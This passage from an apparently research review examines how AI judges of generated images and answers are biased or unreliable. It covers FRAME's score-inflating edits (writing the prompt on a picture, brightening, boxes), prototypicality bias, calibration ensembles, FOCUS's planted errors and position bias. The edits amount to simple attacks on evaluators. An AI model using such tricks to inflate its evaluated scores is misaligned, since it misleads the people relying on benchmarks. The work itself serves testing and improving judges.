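Percentage increases exaggerate the effect on judges that give low scores. For animal images, writing the prompt on the picture raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's average score by 109.6% and LLaVA-OneVision-7B's by 43.9%. In points, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's rise was larger, from 3.17 to 4.56, compared with 0.83 to 1.74 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. For GPT-4.1 and o3, no edit in any domain added more than 0.25 points.

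These are simple edits, and an attacker who optimised a picture against a particular judge could presumably do more.

### How much of the effect could be chance

Hwang and colleagues summarise each judge's vulnerability with an attack success rate. They count an edit as successful in a domain if it raises the judge's average score there by any amount. Not every edit applies to every domain, which leaves 34 combinations of edit and domain. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest rate, 64.71%, and GPT-4o has 67.65%. They cite this as an example of a larger model being no more robust than a smaller one, but the two rates differ by only one combination (22 and 23 out of 34).

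If an edit had no effect and the researchers had tried only one setting of it, random fluctuation in the averages would make about half of the combinations count as successes. Chance produces more successes than that here, because they tried many settings of most edits and reported whichever raised the average most. For text, they tried five positions on the picture. If the five edited averages and the unedited one fluctuate independently around the same value, each of the six is equally likely to be the highest, so the best position beats the unedited picture five times out of six. For brightness, which had 16 settings, the best setting beats it 16 times out of 17.

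By this reasoning, edits that do nothing have an expected success rate of about 82% across all 34 combinations. The published results for all nine judges show 250 successes in 306 combinations, which is also 82%. The match is partly a coincidence, since some settings probably lower scores and some edits clearly raise them, but it does show that the success rate is not evidence of bias.

The selected brightness settings also do not show a preference for bright pictures. Some settings darkened the picture, and for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a darkening setting had the highest average in three of the five domains.

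Two of the effects are hard to explain by chance. Writing the prompt on the picture raised the average score for every judge in every domain, 45 times out of 45, where chance would give about 37 or 38, and several of the rises were large. The boxes, which one of the authors drew by hand without any search, raised scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in all four domains where they applied, but lowered them for LLaVA-OneVision-7B in all four.

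The "Reference Image" label had the opposite effect on GPT-4o. The average score it gave fell in all five domains, even though the researchers had picked the most favourable of five positions for the label. Chance alone would produce this result about once in 7,800 tries. GPT-4o seems to have marked the images down for the label, which is reasonable because nobody had requested that text.

The beauty filter raised the average score for five judges and lowered it for four. The largest rise was 0.07 points, and LLaVA-OneVision's average fell by 0.15, although Hwang and colleagues describe a marked preference among most of the open models.

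The evidence of a bias towards attractive faces is stronger for preference models, which developers train to predict which pictures people will like. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) edited 40 facial attributes one at a time. Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for four of five preference models, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.68. Two scoring models not trained on human preferences did not show this pattern.

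The bias may come from the people who supplied the preferences. Mannering and colleagues showed 47 participants a mix of real photographs and generated faces and told them that all were generated. Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when told to rank by fidelity and quality. A judge that agrees with human raters may therefore still have this kind of bias. FRAME's judges are general models with a different task, so their different reaction is not surprising.

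### Whether the edits are really irrelevant

Hwang and colleagues assume that none of the edits should raise a score. This assumption is most convincing for the edit that writes the prompt on the picture. Adding the text doesn't change whether the picture contains two hot-air balloons, and unrequested text is, if anything, a flaw. Judges may be bad at penalising such flaws. *ImagenWorld* (2026) compared a judge's ratings with human ratings and found that the two agreed most on whether a picture matched its prompt. The judge was too lenient about visual defects, such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts.

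Brightness is a weaker case because the judge's prompt includes "quality, coherence, and relevance", so a judge can fairly reward a picture that becomes clearer. Brightening can also change how well an image matches its prompt, since the outdoor prompts specify the weather and the time of day. For example, it can improve the match for a sunny afternoon and worsen it for midnight. The human raters scored only the match, so their ratings and the judges' scores do not measure quite the same thing.

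Many of the prompts specify a number of objects, and boxes around the objects make them easier to count. A higher score with boxes might therefore be a correction, for example if GPT-4o had overlooked a piano in the unedited picture. People gave indoor scenes an average of 2.48 on a scale from 1 to 5, which corresponds to 1.85 on the judges' scale from 0 to 5. With boxes, GPT-4o's average rose from 1.14 to 2.05, which is closer to the human average, but the averages aren't enough to tell whether the higher scores were corrections.

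A better test would check, picture by picture, whether each edit makes the judge's scores agree less with the human scores. Hwang and colleagues collected the human scores but do not report this comparison. Without it, the rise in scores from boxes shows that GPT-4o is sensitive to them, but not that its new scores are worse.

### Warnings, combined edits and comparisons

Hwang and colleagues tried three prompts meant to make GPT-4.1-mini's scores less sensitive to the edits. One told the model to ignore superficial changes that do not affect the match. Another added the name and definition of the edit that the picture might contain. A third asked for step-by-step reasoning before the score. The first row below gives the average score of the unedited pictures, and the other rows the change in points after each edit. All figures exclude outdoor scenes.

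| Edit | Standard prompt | General warning | Edit named | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average score) | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.72 |
| Brightness | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Prompt written on picture | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| Black border | +0.14 | +0.13 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Boxes | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.06 | +0.07 |

The general warning had almost no effect. Naming the edit removed most of the rise from brightness and from the written prompt, and about half of the rise from the border. Naming the edit therefore worked better than the paper's conclusion that bias persists might suggest, but it has limited practical use because someone running a benchmark rarely knows which edit to name.

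Most of these rises in score are probably real for these pictures rather than due to chance. The researchers chose the settings using the standard prompt, so a chance rise should mostly have disappeared when they scored the pictures again with another prompt. Most of the rises were about the same size with the general warning and with step-by-step reasoning. Showing that the same settings work in general would require new pictures. The rises are also small, at 0.07 to 0.14 points for the edits that raised the score under the standard prompt in this table.

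Changing the judging prompt to ask for reasoning raised GPT-4.1-mini's score for the unedited pictures by 0.36 points, a far larger increase than any of these edits produced.

Combining edits added little to the effect of the best single one.

| Domain | Unedited | Best single edit | Best pair | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Animals | 1.02 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
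| Illustrations | 1.51 | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.54 |
| Indoor scenes | 1.38 | 1.61 | 1.69 | 1.70 |
| Outdoor scenes | 2.71 | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.80 |

A second edit raised the average by 0.01 to 0.08 points, and a third changed it by −0.04 to +0.02. Hwang and colleagues tried every pair of edits and reported the best, so the gain from a second edit may be partly luck. The written prompt appears in the best pair for four of the five domains, which fits the earlier evidence that it has the most consistent effect.

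In the last test, a pairwise comparison, the researchers generated a rival picture for each prompt in the same way as the original. GPT-4.1-mini compared the two in both orders, first with the original unedited and then with the prompt written on it. In four domains, the originals won no more often than their rivals when unedited, but won more often with the prompt written on them.

For people, the edit substantially raised the original set's share of wins, from 19.5% to 27.0%, while the rivals' share fell from 25.0% to 23.0%. The remaining verdicts were ties. For indoor scenes, the edited set led by 33.5% to 33.0%, a difference of one verdict out of 200, since 100 pairs were each judged in two orders. The lead for outdoor scenes was equally narrow. The edit raised the share of wins, but the resulting lead was slight in two of the four domains.

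### Preferring the typical picture

An unedited picture can also get too high a score. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether evaluators favour pictures that look typical of their category. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, but a picture of either is equally correct when the request is for a bird.

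One of their prompts describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch. The wrong picture shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. An evaluator fails if it scores the wrong picture as high as the correct one or higher.

To make many such pairs, Roy and colleagues had language models write a neutral prompt and two descriptions. One keeps every detail but names an unusual animal or object. The other names a typical one and changes a single detail (number, colour or position) of something else in the scene. Three image generators turned the descriptions into pictures. Two multimodal models then checked each picture against its own description, without seeing the other picture. This left 45,400 pairs.

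The benchmark also covers people, where "typical" means fitting a social stereotype. One prompt asks for an uneducated person in a study with exactly one closed book on the desk. For an unfavourable trait such as "uneducated", the typical picture shows someone from a disadvantaged group, and the correct but less typical picture shows someone from a privileged group.

The table compares average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, on 300 examples that people also rated. Each cell gives the score for the correct picture, then the score for the typical but wrong one. CLIPScore measures the similarity between a model's internal representations of the text and the picture. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. Unlike the judges discussed so far, these two metrics involve no judging instructions or written verdict.

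| Evaluator | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.51 |
| VQAScore | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 / 0.26 | 0.56 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 0.33 |
| ProtoScore | 0.83 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.57 | 0.89 / 0.54 |
| Human raters | 0.89 / 0.24 | 0.50 / 0.17 | 0.84 / 0.40 |

CLIPScore gave the wrong picture a higher average score for animals and people, and VQAScore did so for people. GPT-4o barely distinguished the two pictures, except for objects. GPT-5 did much better, and for people its gap of 0.31 was close to the human gap of 0.33.

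Roy and colleagues also report the gap between the two scores, separately for pairs an evaluator ranked correctly and pairs on which it failed. Together with the averages, these gaps imply that GPT-4o failed on about 60% of the pairs for animals and people and 40% of those for objects. For GPT-5, they imply failure on about 30% of the pairs for animals, 25% for people and almost none for objects. These estimates are rough because the published averages and gaps are not fully consistent for every evaluator.

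GPT-5's failures on animals were also mild. When it failed, the average gap in favour of the wrong picture was 0.000, so these failures were ties. The judges used a four-point scale, which easily produces ties. When GPT-4o failed on animals, the average gap was 0.417, more than one step on that scale.

The gap between two averages does not show why an evaluator failed. An evaluator that could not count branches would score both pictures about the same, as GPT-4o did on average, even if it had no preference for cats over cockroaches. The large gaps in GPT-4o's failures suggest that something pushed its scores towards the wrong picture, but it may have miscounted the branches in the correct one. Swapping the animals would help distinguish miscounting from a preference for typical pictures. If GPT-4o still failed when the cat was in the correct picture and the cockroach in the wrong one, typicality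 could not be the cause. CLIPScore's negative gaps are better evidence of a preference for typical pictures, because an inability to judge the pictures would not by itself make the wrong one score higher on average.

Some of the pairs may also be faulty. A person checked 900 images that the filtering models had accepted or rejected and disagreed with 14% of the decisions. General picture quality is an unlikely explanation, because two automatic measures of it gave nearly identical averages for the correct and wrong pictures.

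Roy and colleagues propose ProtoScore as a fix, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on contrasts between correct pictures and typical but wrong ones. It ranked the correct picture higher on average in all three domains, and its mistakes were small, with average gaps below 0.07. It takes 2.67 seconds per item, compared with 28.08 for GPT-5. But the benchmark tests the same kind of contrast that ProtoScore was trained on, so the results do not show that it would be a better judge of ordinary pictures. GPT-5 separated the pictures more clearly without such training.

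*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) found a similar difference between older metrics and a language-model judge. It examines pictures that wrongly show something the prompt mentions, such as an object that a character only thinks about. When comparing one such picture with a correct one, CLIPScore and two preference models, PickScore and HPSv2, scored the wrong picture higher in 64% to 66% of pairs. The language-model judge scored the correct picture higher in 88%.

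VQAScore scored the correct picture higher in 95% of pairs when the prompt said something was absent, but scored the wrong picture higher in 75% of pairs when the prompt used figurative language.

### New seeds and invisible changes

A good evaluator should also give similar results when someone repeats the evaluation. In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) ran two tests of this on the automatic metrics CLIPScore, VQAScore and DSGScore. DSGScore breaks a prompt into simple questions and checks the answers against the picture.

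In the first test, four image generators each made pictures for 1,000 prompts, using three seeds. A seed sets the random noise a generator starts from, so a new seed gives a new picture for the same prompt. VQAScore ranked the four generators in the same order for all three seeds. CLIPScore and DSGScore each swapped two generators on one of the seeds, and Zhang and Wan conclude that these two scores are less trustworthy.

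That conclusion is too harsh, because the seed changes the images and not the metric. Even a perfect metric would sometimes swap the ranks of two equally good generators. CLIPScore swapped PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose average scores differed by 0.02, 0.13 and 0.01 points on the three seeds. Zhang and Wan argue that narrow margins can't be the whole explanation, but they cite only the 0.13 gap. The other two gaps suggest that CLIPScore barely distinguishes the two generators. This is not instability, though it may well be a fault, since their VQAScore averages differed by about ten points.

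Zhang and Wan's second test suits this question better because it leaves the picture practically the same. They added 1 to every colour value below 255, on a scale from 0 to 255. The change is invisible, so any movement in the score is a flaw in the metric.

| Change in score | VQAScore | CLIPScore | DSGScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per picture | 0.44 | 0.74 | 3.09 |
| Largest | 10.36 | 7.30 | 50.00 |

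For a picture of a green hot rod, VQAScore fell from 43.85 to 33.49. CLIPScore's average change looks small, but the four generators' averages were all within 0.63 points of each other. If the changes are random in direction, they would mostly cancel out over 1,000 pictures and move a generator's average by only about 0.03. The ranking of generators could therefore stay the same while individual scores remain unreliable, and that unreliability matters when people use the scores to filter pictures one at a time.

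### Repeating the judgment itself

Neither test includes repeated judgments of the same picture. With multimodal judges, researchers usually repeat a judgment by sending the same request again, as Lee and colleagues did to measure variance between runs.

A model's verdicts on pairs of images can be very repeatable. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) had models judge each pair three times. Claude changed its ranking in 0.95% of trials for colourfulness, 1.27% for overall preference and 1.90% for contrast.

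However, the average score can stay stable between runs while the gaps between models change. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of generated videos, ran the same judging procedure twice and got overall means of 4.104 and 4.109. But the gap between the top and middle groups of models shrank from 119 to 76 rating points, and the gap between the middle and bottom groups shrank from 159 to 101. The groups stayed in the same order, but the smaller gaps in the second run give less reason for confidence in that order.

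*PixelBench* (2026), which tests models on pixel art, shows how to separate the judge's noise from the randomness of making a picture. Three models created every artwork three times, and the judge scored each version once. The scores vary because the artworks differ and because the judge is noisy. If these sources are independent, their variances add:

variance across versions = variance from creation + variance from judging

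When the judge scored the same artwork repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 2.30 points. If scores across versions of an artwork had a standard deviation of 5, for example, the standard deviation due to creation would be √(5² − 2.30²), or about 4.4. Judge noise of this size can easily reverse a comparison of two artworks, but over 100 tasks it contributes a standard error of only about 0.23 points to a model's average. Zhang and Wan could also have subtracted the judge's variance in their test with new seeds.

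Scores usually change more when the judge is replaced than when the same judge is run again. *WorldCast* (2026) rescored the same outputs with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model GLM-5.3-Flash. GLM-5.3-Flash gave higher scores and Gemini gave lower ones, but the ranking of the judged models stayed largely the same. *GREP* (2026) had a similar result with generated rooms. When Claude Fable 5 replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the scores of five scenes changed by 0.3 to 6.7 points, and the score of the sixth scene changed by 16.8. An absolute score therefore means little unless the judge is named, and six scenes are too few to establish how consistent comparisons remain when the judge changes.

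### Confidence and calibration

A judge can supply a probability along with its verdict, which can help identify unreliable verdicts. The simplest source is the model's own output. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) uses the probability that the judge assigns to each possible rating. The more widely the probability is spread across ratings, the less confident the judge is.

Such confidence is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the judge is right. Of 200 verdicts given with 90% confidence, about 180 should be correct. Researchers usually measure this by sorting verdicts into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. A judge whose confidence is always 90% but whose accuracy is 70% has an error of 0.20.

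Calibration is not the same as accuracy. A judge that guesses between two pictures and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated and useless.

Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues, in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, try to improve calibration by asking the same question in several ways. Their judge is GPT-4o, and its task is to choose the better of two generated pictures. The method has four steps:

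1. The judge compares the pictures several times, each time with a differently worded prompt that asks for the same thing, and gives a probability for each possible verdict.
2. A separate model sorts pictures into groups by appearance. A picture can belong partly to several groups, depending on how similar it is to each.
3. A small set of pairs with known human preferences determines how much weight each prompt gets within each group. Prompts that gave the human choice a high probability get more weight. A penalty keeps all the weight from going to one prompt unless it is clearly better than the others.
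4. For a new pair, the final probability is a weighted average over the prompts, using the weights of the groups that the pictures resemble.

In symbols, let p(y | x, a) be the probability of verdict y on pictures x with prompt a. Let p(z | x) be the degree to which x belongs to group z, and w(z, a) the weight of prompt a in that group. Then:

p(y | x) = Σ over z of p(z | x) × Σ over a of w(z, a) × p(y | x, a)

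An earlier method learned one set of weights for all inputs. Slyman and colleagues added the grouping because they suspected that the best prompt depends on the kind of picture. They found that a prompt casting the judge as a landscape artist had the most weight for pictures of fields and skies.

They tested the method on about 14,400 comparisons from HPSv2, a dataset of human preferences between generated pictures. The results below use ten prompts and 20 pairs with known preferences. The last column comes from a different test, in which the judge compared pictures of people that shared a caption and were assumed to be equally good, so the ideal confidence is 0.50.

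| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Largest gap in any bin | Confidence when pictures are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt chosen at random | 66.7% | 0.260 | 0.401 | 0.839 |
| Best single prompt on the 20 pairs | 81.2% | 0.127 | 0.317 | 0.831 |
| Plain average of ten prompts | 80.4% | 0.142 | 0.250 | 0.656 |
| One set of learned weights | 81.0% | 0.114 | 0.285 | 0.715 |
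| Separate weights for each group | 82.0% | 0.091 | 0.189 | 0.705 |

Using only 20 examples to choose the best of ten prompts, instead of relying on an arbitrary one, raised accuracy by 14.5 percentage points. The full method added less than one more point. Repeating a single prompt would not reveal this sensitivity to wording.

The full method has a larger effect on confidence, reducing the calibration error by about a third compared with a plain average and by about a fifth compared with a single set of learned weights. A user could accept the confident verdicts and send the others to human raters. The method had the lowest error rate of those tested, whatever share of verdicts was accepted. It requires ten calls to the judge for each comparison instead of one.

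It is less clear that matching prompts to kinds of picture explains the gain. Results were almost identical with 4 and 64 groups, with accuracy between 81.9% and 82.0% and a calibration error of 0.090 or 0.091. With 20 labelled pairs and 64 groups, most groups can have few or no labelled pictures that closely resemble them, so the method can hardly have learned which prompt suits each group. Assigning pictures to groups at random would show whether the grouping matters.

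Even with the full method, GPT-4o was about 70% confident when neither picture should have been preferable, and a plain average did better. Some of this confidence may be justified, because two pictures with the same caption can differ in quality. But other evidence suggests that judges are too reluctant to call a tie. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three judges compared how strongly the pictures in 60 pairs expressed a value. The human majority rated the pictures about the same in 30 pairs, while the judges' majority did so in only 5. The judges agreed with each other in 74% of cases, more than the human annotators did, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

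Combining judging prompts also can't remove a bias that they all share. In FRAME, writing a picture's prompt on the picture raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores under all four judging prompts, so averaging them would preserve the effect. Slyman and colleagues did not test pictures edited to raise their scores, and a judge that is well calibrated on ordinary pictures may be overconfident about edited ones.

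## Scoring one output, comparing two, or using a reference

A judge that scores a single output has to rate it on an absolute scale, while one that compares two outputs only has to find a difference between them and decide which output it makes better. Small errors should therefore be easier to catch by comparison, and the evidence mostly supports this. But the result of a comparison can also depend on a difference that doesn't matter, or on which output appears first.

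### How FOCUS plants errors

The most direct test is FOCUS, a benchmark by Khan and colleagues that pairs original outputs with altered copies. In 3,097 of its 4,089 pairs, the copy has one of 39 kinds of error, and in the other 992 the change should not affect the score.

The original outputs are responses to 600 questions about pictures and 750 prompts asking for a picture, all from existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, Gemini 3 Pro Image made the pictures, and people checked both. To plant an error in an answer, Khan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the picture, the question, the answer and a description of the kind of error they wanted. In one answer, it changed the strawberries on a table to raspberries. To plant an error in a picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an editing instruction and the image model carried it out. One edit changed the painted word "RESERVED" to "RESERVEB".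 Another erased the wooden board of a trail sign and left its lettering floating.

Human annotators then compared every copy with its original. They kept an error if it was subtle but meaningful enough to deserve a lower score, and rejected it if it was obvious or nonsensical. They put a copy in the harmless set if the change deserved no penalty, as with a paraphrase or an image edit that did not contradict the prompt.

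Of the 1,253 text errors, 131 are debatable because the copy only loses detail, as when "a woman is in a Tesla" becomes "a woman is in a vehicle". The new statement is still true, so a judge that gives the copy the same score as the original has not clearly missed anything.

### Errors missed in each format

The four judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model Qwen3.5-397B, all at their highest reasoning setting. The table gives the percentage of errors each judge missed with the plainest prompts.

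| Judge | Image-to-text: single score | Pairwise | With reference | Text-to-image: single score | Pairwise | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3 | 13.1 | 15.1 | 46.2 | 31.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1 | 15.7 | 18.7 | 53.6 | 31.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 53.1 | 36.1 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 14.3 | 21.8 | 54.8 | 32.8 | 27.8 |

Every judge missed the most errors when scoring a single output. Khan and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison is the most reliable format, but for pictures this holds only with more elaborate prompts. With plain prompts, all four judges missed fewer picture errors when they had a reference than when they compared two outputs.

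A "miss" means something different in each format, so the columns are not strictly comparable. In single-answer scoring, the judge scores the original and the copy separately from 1 to 5, and misses the error if the scores are equal. Any difference counts as detection, even if the copy scores higher. In pairwise comparison, the judge can choose one output, call both equally good, or call both unacceptable, and it misses the error unless it chooses the original. In reference-guided scoring, the judge sees the original as a reference answer and misses the error if it gives the copy full marks, so a judge that never gave full marks would have no misses.

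The coarse scale probably explains part of the gap. An error worth half a point can go unrecorded in a whole-number score, whereas a comparison can reflect a difference of any size. The wording of the prompts does not seem to explain why judges missed fewer errors when comparing. The plain prompt for scoring one answer includes instructions to check it against the image and watch for invented details, while the plain prompt for comparing two answers lists helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and other qualities but never mentions the image.

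When judges scored one answer at a time, they had the most trouble with visible details (a wrong colour, an object that isn't there) and with the meaning of a scene, such as a kimono described as a sari. They missed far fewer errors of both kinds when comparing two answers. Among errors in the pictures themselves, violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to catch in both formats, and clashes of style or theme were the easiest. When judges were also given a reference picture, errors in the text within a picture became unusually hard to catch, possibly because a judge matching two nearly identical pictures accepts the overall resemblance without reading the letters.

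### The harmless edits

A judge that marked down every altered copy would miss no errors, so miss rates should be read alongside results on harmless edits, just as Bias-Deviation should be read alongside Bias-Conformity.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest example. When it scored answers to picture questions one at a time, its score stayed the same for 32.3% of the errors and 43.4% of the harmless edits. It reacted to errors more often, but its scores were not very steady, since they changed for more than half of the harmless edits. In pairwise comparison, the figures for errors and harmless edits were 13.1% and 14.6%. The paper defines the pairwise measure once, as the share of cases in which the judge fails to choose the original alone, and the caption of the results table covers both errors and harmless edits. By that definition, Gemini preferred the original to about 87% of the copies with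 an error and about 85% of the copies with a harmless edit.

The next table shows the percentage of harmless edits that left the verdict unaffected minus the percentage of errors that did, again with the plain prompts. A perfect judge would get 100, and a judge that reacted to errors and harmless edits equally often would get 0. Gaps of less than about five points could be due to chance.

| Judge | Image-to-text: single score | Pairwise | With reference | Text-to-image: single score | Pairwise | With reference |
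|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 8.5 | −4.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 9.1 | −3.0 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | −10.0 | 2.8 | 10.9 | −1.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9.4 | −0.3 | 4.3 | 13.5 | −12.5 | 5.2 |

No format does well here, but pairwise comparison does worse than both single scores and scoring with a reference in all eight cases. For pictures, all 16 pairwise gaps are negative, including those from the three more elaborate prompts. If the gap measures what it appears to, judges chose the original more often when the edit was harmless than when it introduced an error.

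Khan and colleagues report that pairwise comparison is the least stable format. They suggest that judges "forced to choose" will prefer one output even when both are equally good. Their prompts did allow a tie, but the judges may rarely use that option, like the judges in *Whose Values Are Generated?*.

A reluctance to call ties does not fully explain the figures. A judge that picked at random between two equally good outputs would choose the edited copy about half the time, so the harmless figure would be near 50%, but Gemini's was 14.6%. Khan and colleagues may have counted only ties for the harmless set, in which case the figure does not show which output the judge preferred. Or they may have counted the original as chosen if it won in either of the two orders they ran, which would make it look preferred too often. Neither reading matches the paper's definition very well.

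Taken at face value, the figures suggest that part of the pairwise advantage comes from a preference for unedited outputs. Rewriting an answer can make it slightly less fluent, and editing an image can soften a texture or disturb the lighting outside the intended area. A judge that detected such traces would choose the original whether or not the copy contained an error. It would score well on FOCUS, but detecting edits would not help it compare two ordinary outputs.

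A more charitable explanation is that the harmless edits made the outputs slightly worse. Annotators reviewed these edits in the same way as the planted errors, by deciding whether each change deserved a lower score, which is a coarser question than which of two outputs is better. An edit that removes a nice background detail may not contradict the prompt, but a person who had to choose might still prefer the original. The judging instructions for pictures include composition and visual quality, so a judge with the same preference would be following them.

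This doesn't easily explain the negative gaps, because a slight blemish should still count for less than an error. The way the annotators filtered the errors may explain them. They threw out errors that were too obvious, so those that remained are small, like the single wrong letter in "RESERVEB". Harmless edits didn't have to be small. If judges tend to choose the original whenever they can see a change, they will choose it more often over large harmless edits than over tiny errors.

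Two additions to FOCUS would help settle this. People could compare the harmless pairs without knowing which output is the original. Khan and colleagues could also have the editing models make a harmless change to each original, then pair the results with the copies that contain errors, so that both outputs show traces of editing. Until then, a 13% miss rate in pairwise comparison is weak evidence that a judge recognises 87% of errors as errors.

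### Naming criteria, more reasoning and written explanations

Khan and colleagues recommend asking for a separate verdict on each of several named criteria, such as relevance, visual grounding and completeness. This appears to help a lot, reducing the share of errors missed in single-answer scoring from 45.8% to 33.7%, averaged over the four judges and both kinds of task.

But scoring separate criteria also reduced the share of harmless edits that left the score unchanged, from 54.3% to 41.4%. The gap between this share and the miss rate went from 8.5 points to 7.7, so the judges changed their scores more often but were no better at telling errors from harmless edits. Khan and colleagues' counting rule makes this likely. They count an error as missed only if the scores on *all* the relevant criteria stay the same, and a judge that gives several scores has several chances to change one. Repeating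 the scoring with nothing altered would show how much of the drop in missed errors is noise. When the judges were given descriptions of what each score from 1 to 5 means, without separate criteria, the average miss rate rose slightly to 47.4%.

More reasoning had mixed effects. It reduced misses when judges scored answers about pictures one at a time, but a medium amount worked best for scoring generated pictures, and low or medium generally beat high for pairwise comparison. The main results use the high setting, so they may somewhat understate how well the judges can do. However, these comparisons cover only errors, and a lower miss rate at a lower setting might again come with more reactions to harmless edits.

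Judges also noted some errors in their written explanations but left the score unchanged. Khan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the Gemini judge's explanations and report whether they identified any mistake. Counting those cases as detected improved the results only marginally, and more for single scores than for comparisons. Even this gain may be overstated, because an explanation that mentioned a problem other than the planted error would also count. Most of the missed errors do not seem to appear in the explanations, so reading them would help less than using a better judge.

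### How much depends on the reference

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), the benchmark on which FOCUS is modelled, found that judges in text-only evaluation did relatively well when they had a reference.

The reference in FOCUS makes the task unusually easy because the copy was made from it, so a judge can find the error by looking for the one place where they differ. Khan and colleagues therefore generated new references that paraphrased the original answers or showed a different but correct picture. For answers about pictures, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8%, and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. For generated pictures, the miss rate fell from 21.7% to 16.5% for Gemini and from 27.8% to 17.3% for Qwen.

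Khan and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that judges of pictures benefit from a visually different reference. It could equally mean that the judges took off a mark because the copy looked different from the reference, since this format counts any score below full marks as a detection, whatever the reason. Results for the harmless edits with the new references would distinguish the two explanations, but the published comparison covers only errors. In practice, a reference almost always differs from the output in many harmless ways, and a good answer may lose marks for taking a different approach.

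### When comparison is worth the cost

Like FOCUS, *GenArena* (2026) supports pairwise comparison. It tested open models on pairs of outputs for which people had chosen the better one. In image generation, image editing and video, the judges agreed with those choices more often when they compared the two outputs than when they scored each separately. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, judged edits better by comparison than EditScore-72B, a much larger specialised model that scores one output at a time. The correct answer was the output people chose, so a preference for untouched originals is unlikely to explain the advantage of comparison. Some of that advantage may come from ties, because a judge that gives both outputs the same score has not identified the one people preferred.

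Comparison seems to work best when there is a real difference between the two outputs. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the judges' majority agreed with the human majority on 22 of the 30 pairs in which people preferred one picture. Most of the judges' errors were on pairs that people considered equal. A false preference between equal images may not matter to someone choosing which one to publish, but it matters more to someone testing whether a new model is better than the old one.

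The number of calls to the judge also limits how widely people can use comparison. Training a model often requires verdicts on a group of its outputs. Comparing every pair among eight outputs in both orders takes 56 calls, while scoring each one takes eight in total. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which trains a judge of generated pictures, notes that comparing only some of the pairs takes fewer calls but makes an output's reward depend on which others it is compared with. The paper uses pairwise preferences to train the judge, which then scores outputs one at a time.

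Ranking several outputs at once is another compromise. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), a benchmark of generated mobile apps, avoids single scores because the same screenshot can get different scores at different times and candidates of similar quality get the same whole-number score. Instead, the judge ranks the candidates together, with the original design hidden among them. If the judge puts the original in the wrong place, the researchers discard the ranking and try again.

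Checking whether a judge ranks the hidden original first can reveal a bad ranking, but passing the check is weak evidence that the rest of the ranking is right. A judge that ranked five candidates and the original at random would put the original first one time in six. After enough attempts it would pass, but its order for the other five would still be random. The share of rankings that fail the check is more informative than a single pass, and the same paper also uses the hidden original to choose between judges.

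### Position bias

To measure position bias, researchers show the judge each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. A judge without the bias chooses the same output both times. If a judge chooses the same position both times, the order decided the verdict. The share of verdicts that change measures how often this happens. The direction of the changes also matters, because a judge whose changed verdicts favor each position equally often may just be guessing on close pairs.

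Repeating a judgment in the same order does not detect position bias. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro compare videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. Three runs in the same order agreed on 83% to 87% of pairs, but the human edits' share of wins fell sharply when they moved from first to second place, because the judge favoured whichever video came first.

The benchmark nevertheless always put the human edit first in its comparison with human opinion, and took a majority vote of three runs. Voting reduces noise but doesn't remove the order effect, which presumably favored the human edits here.

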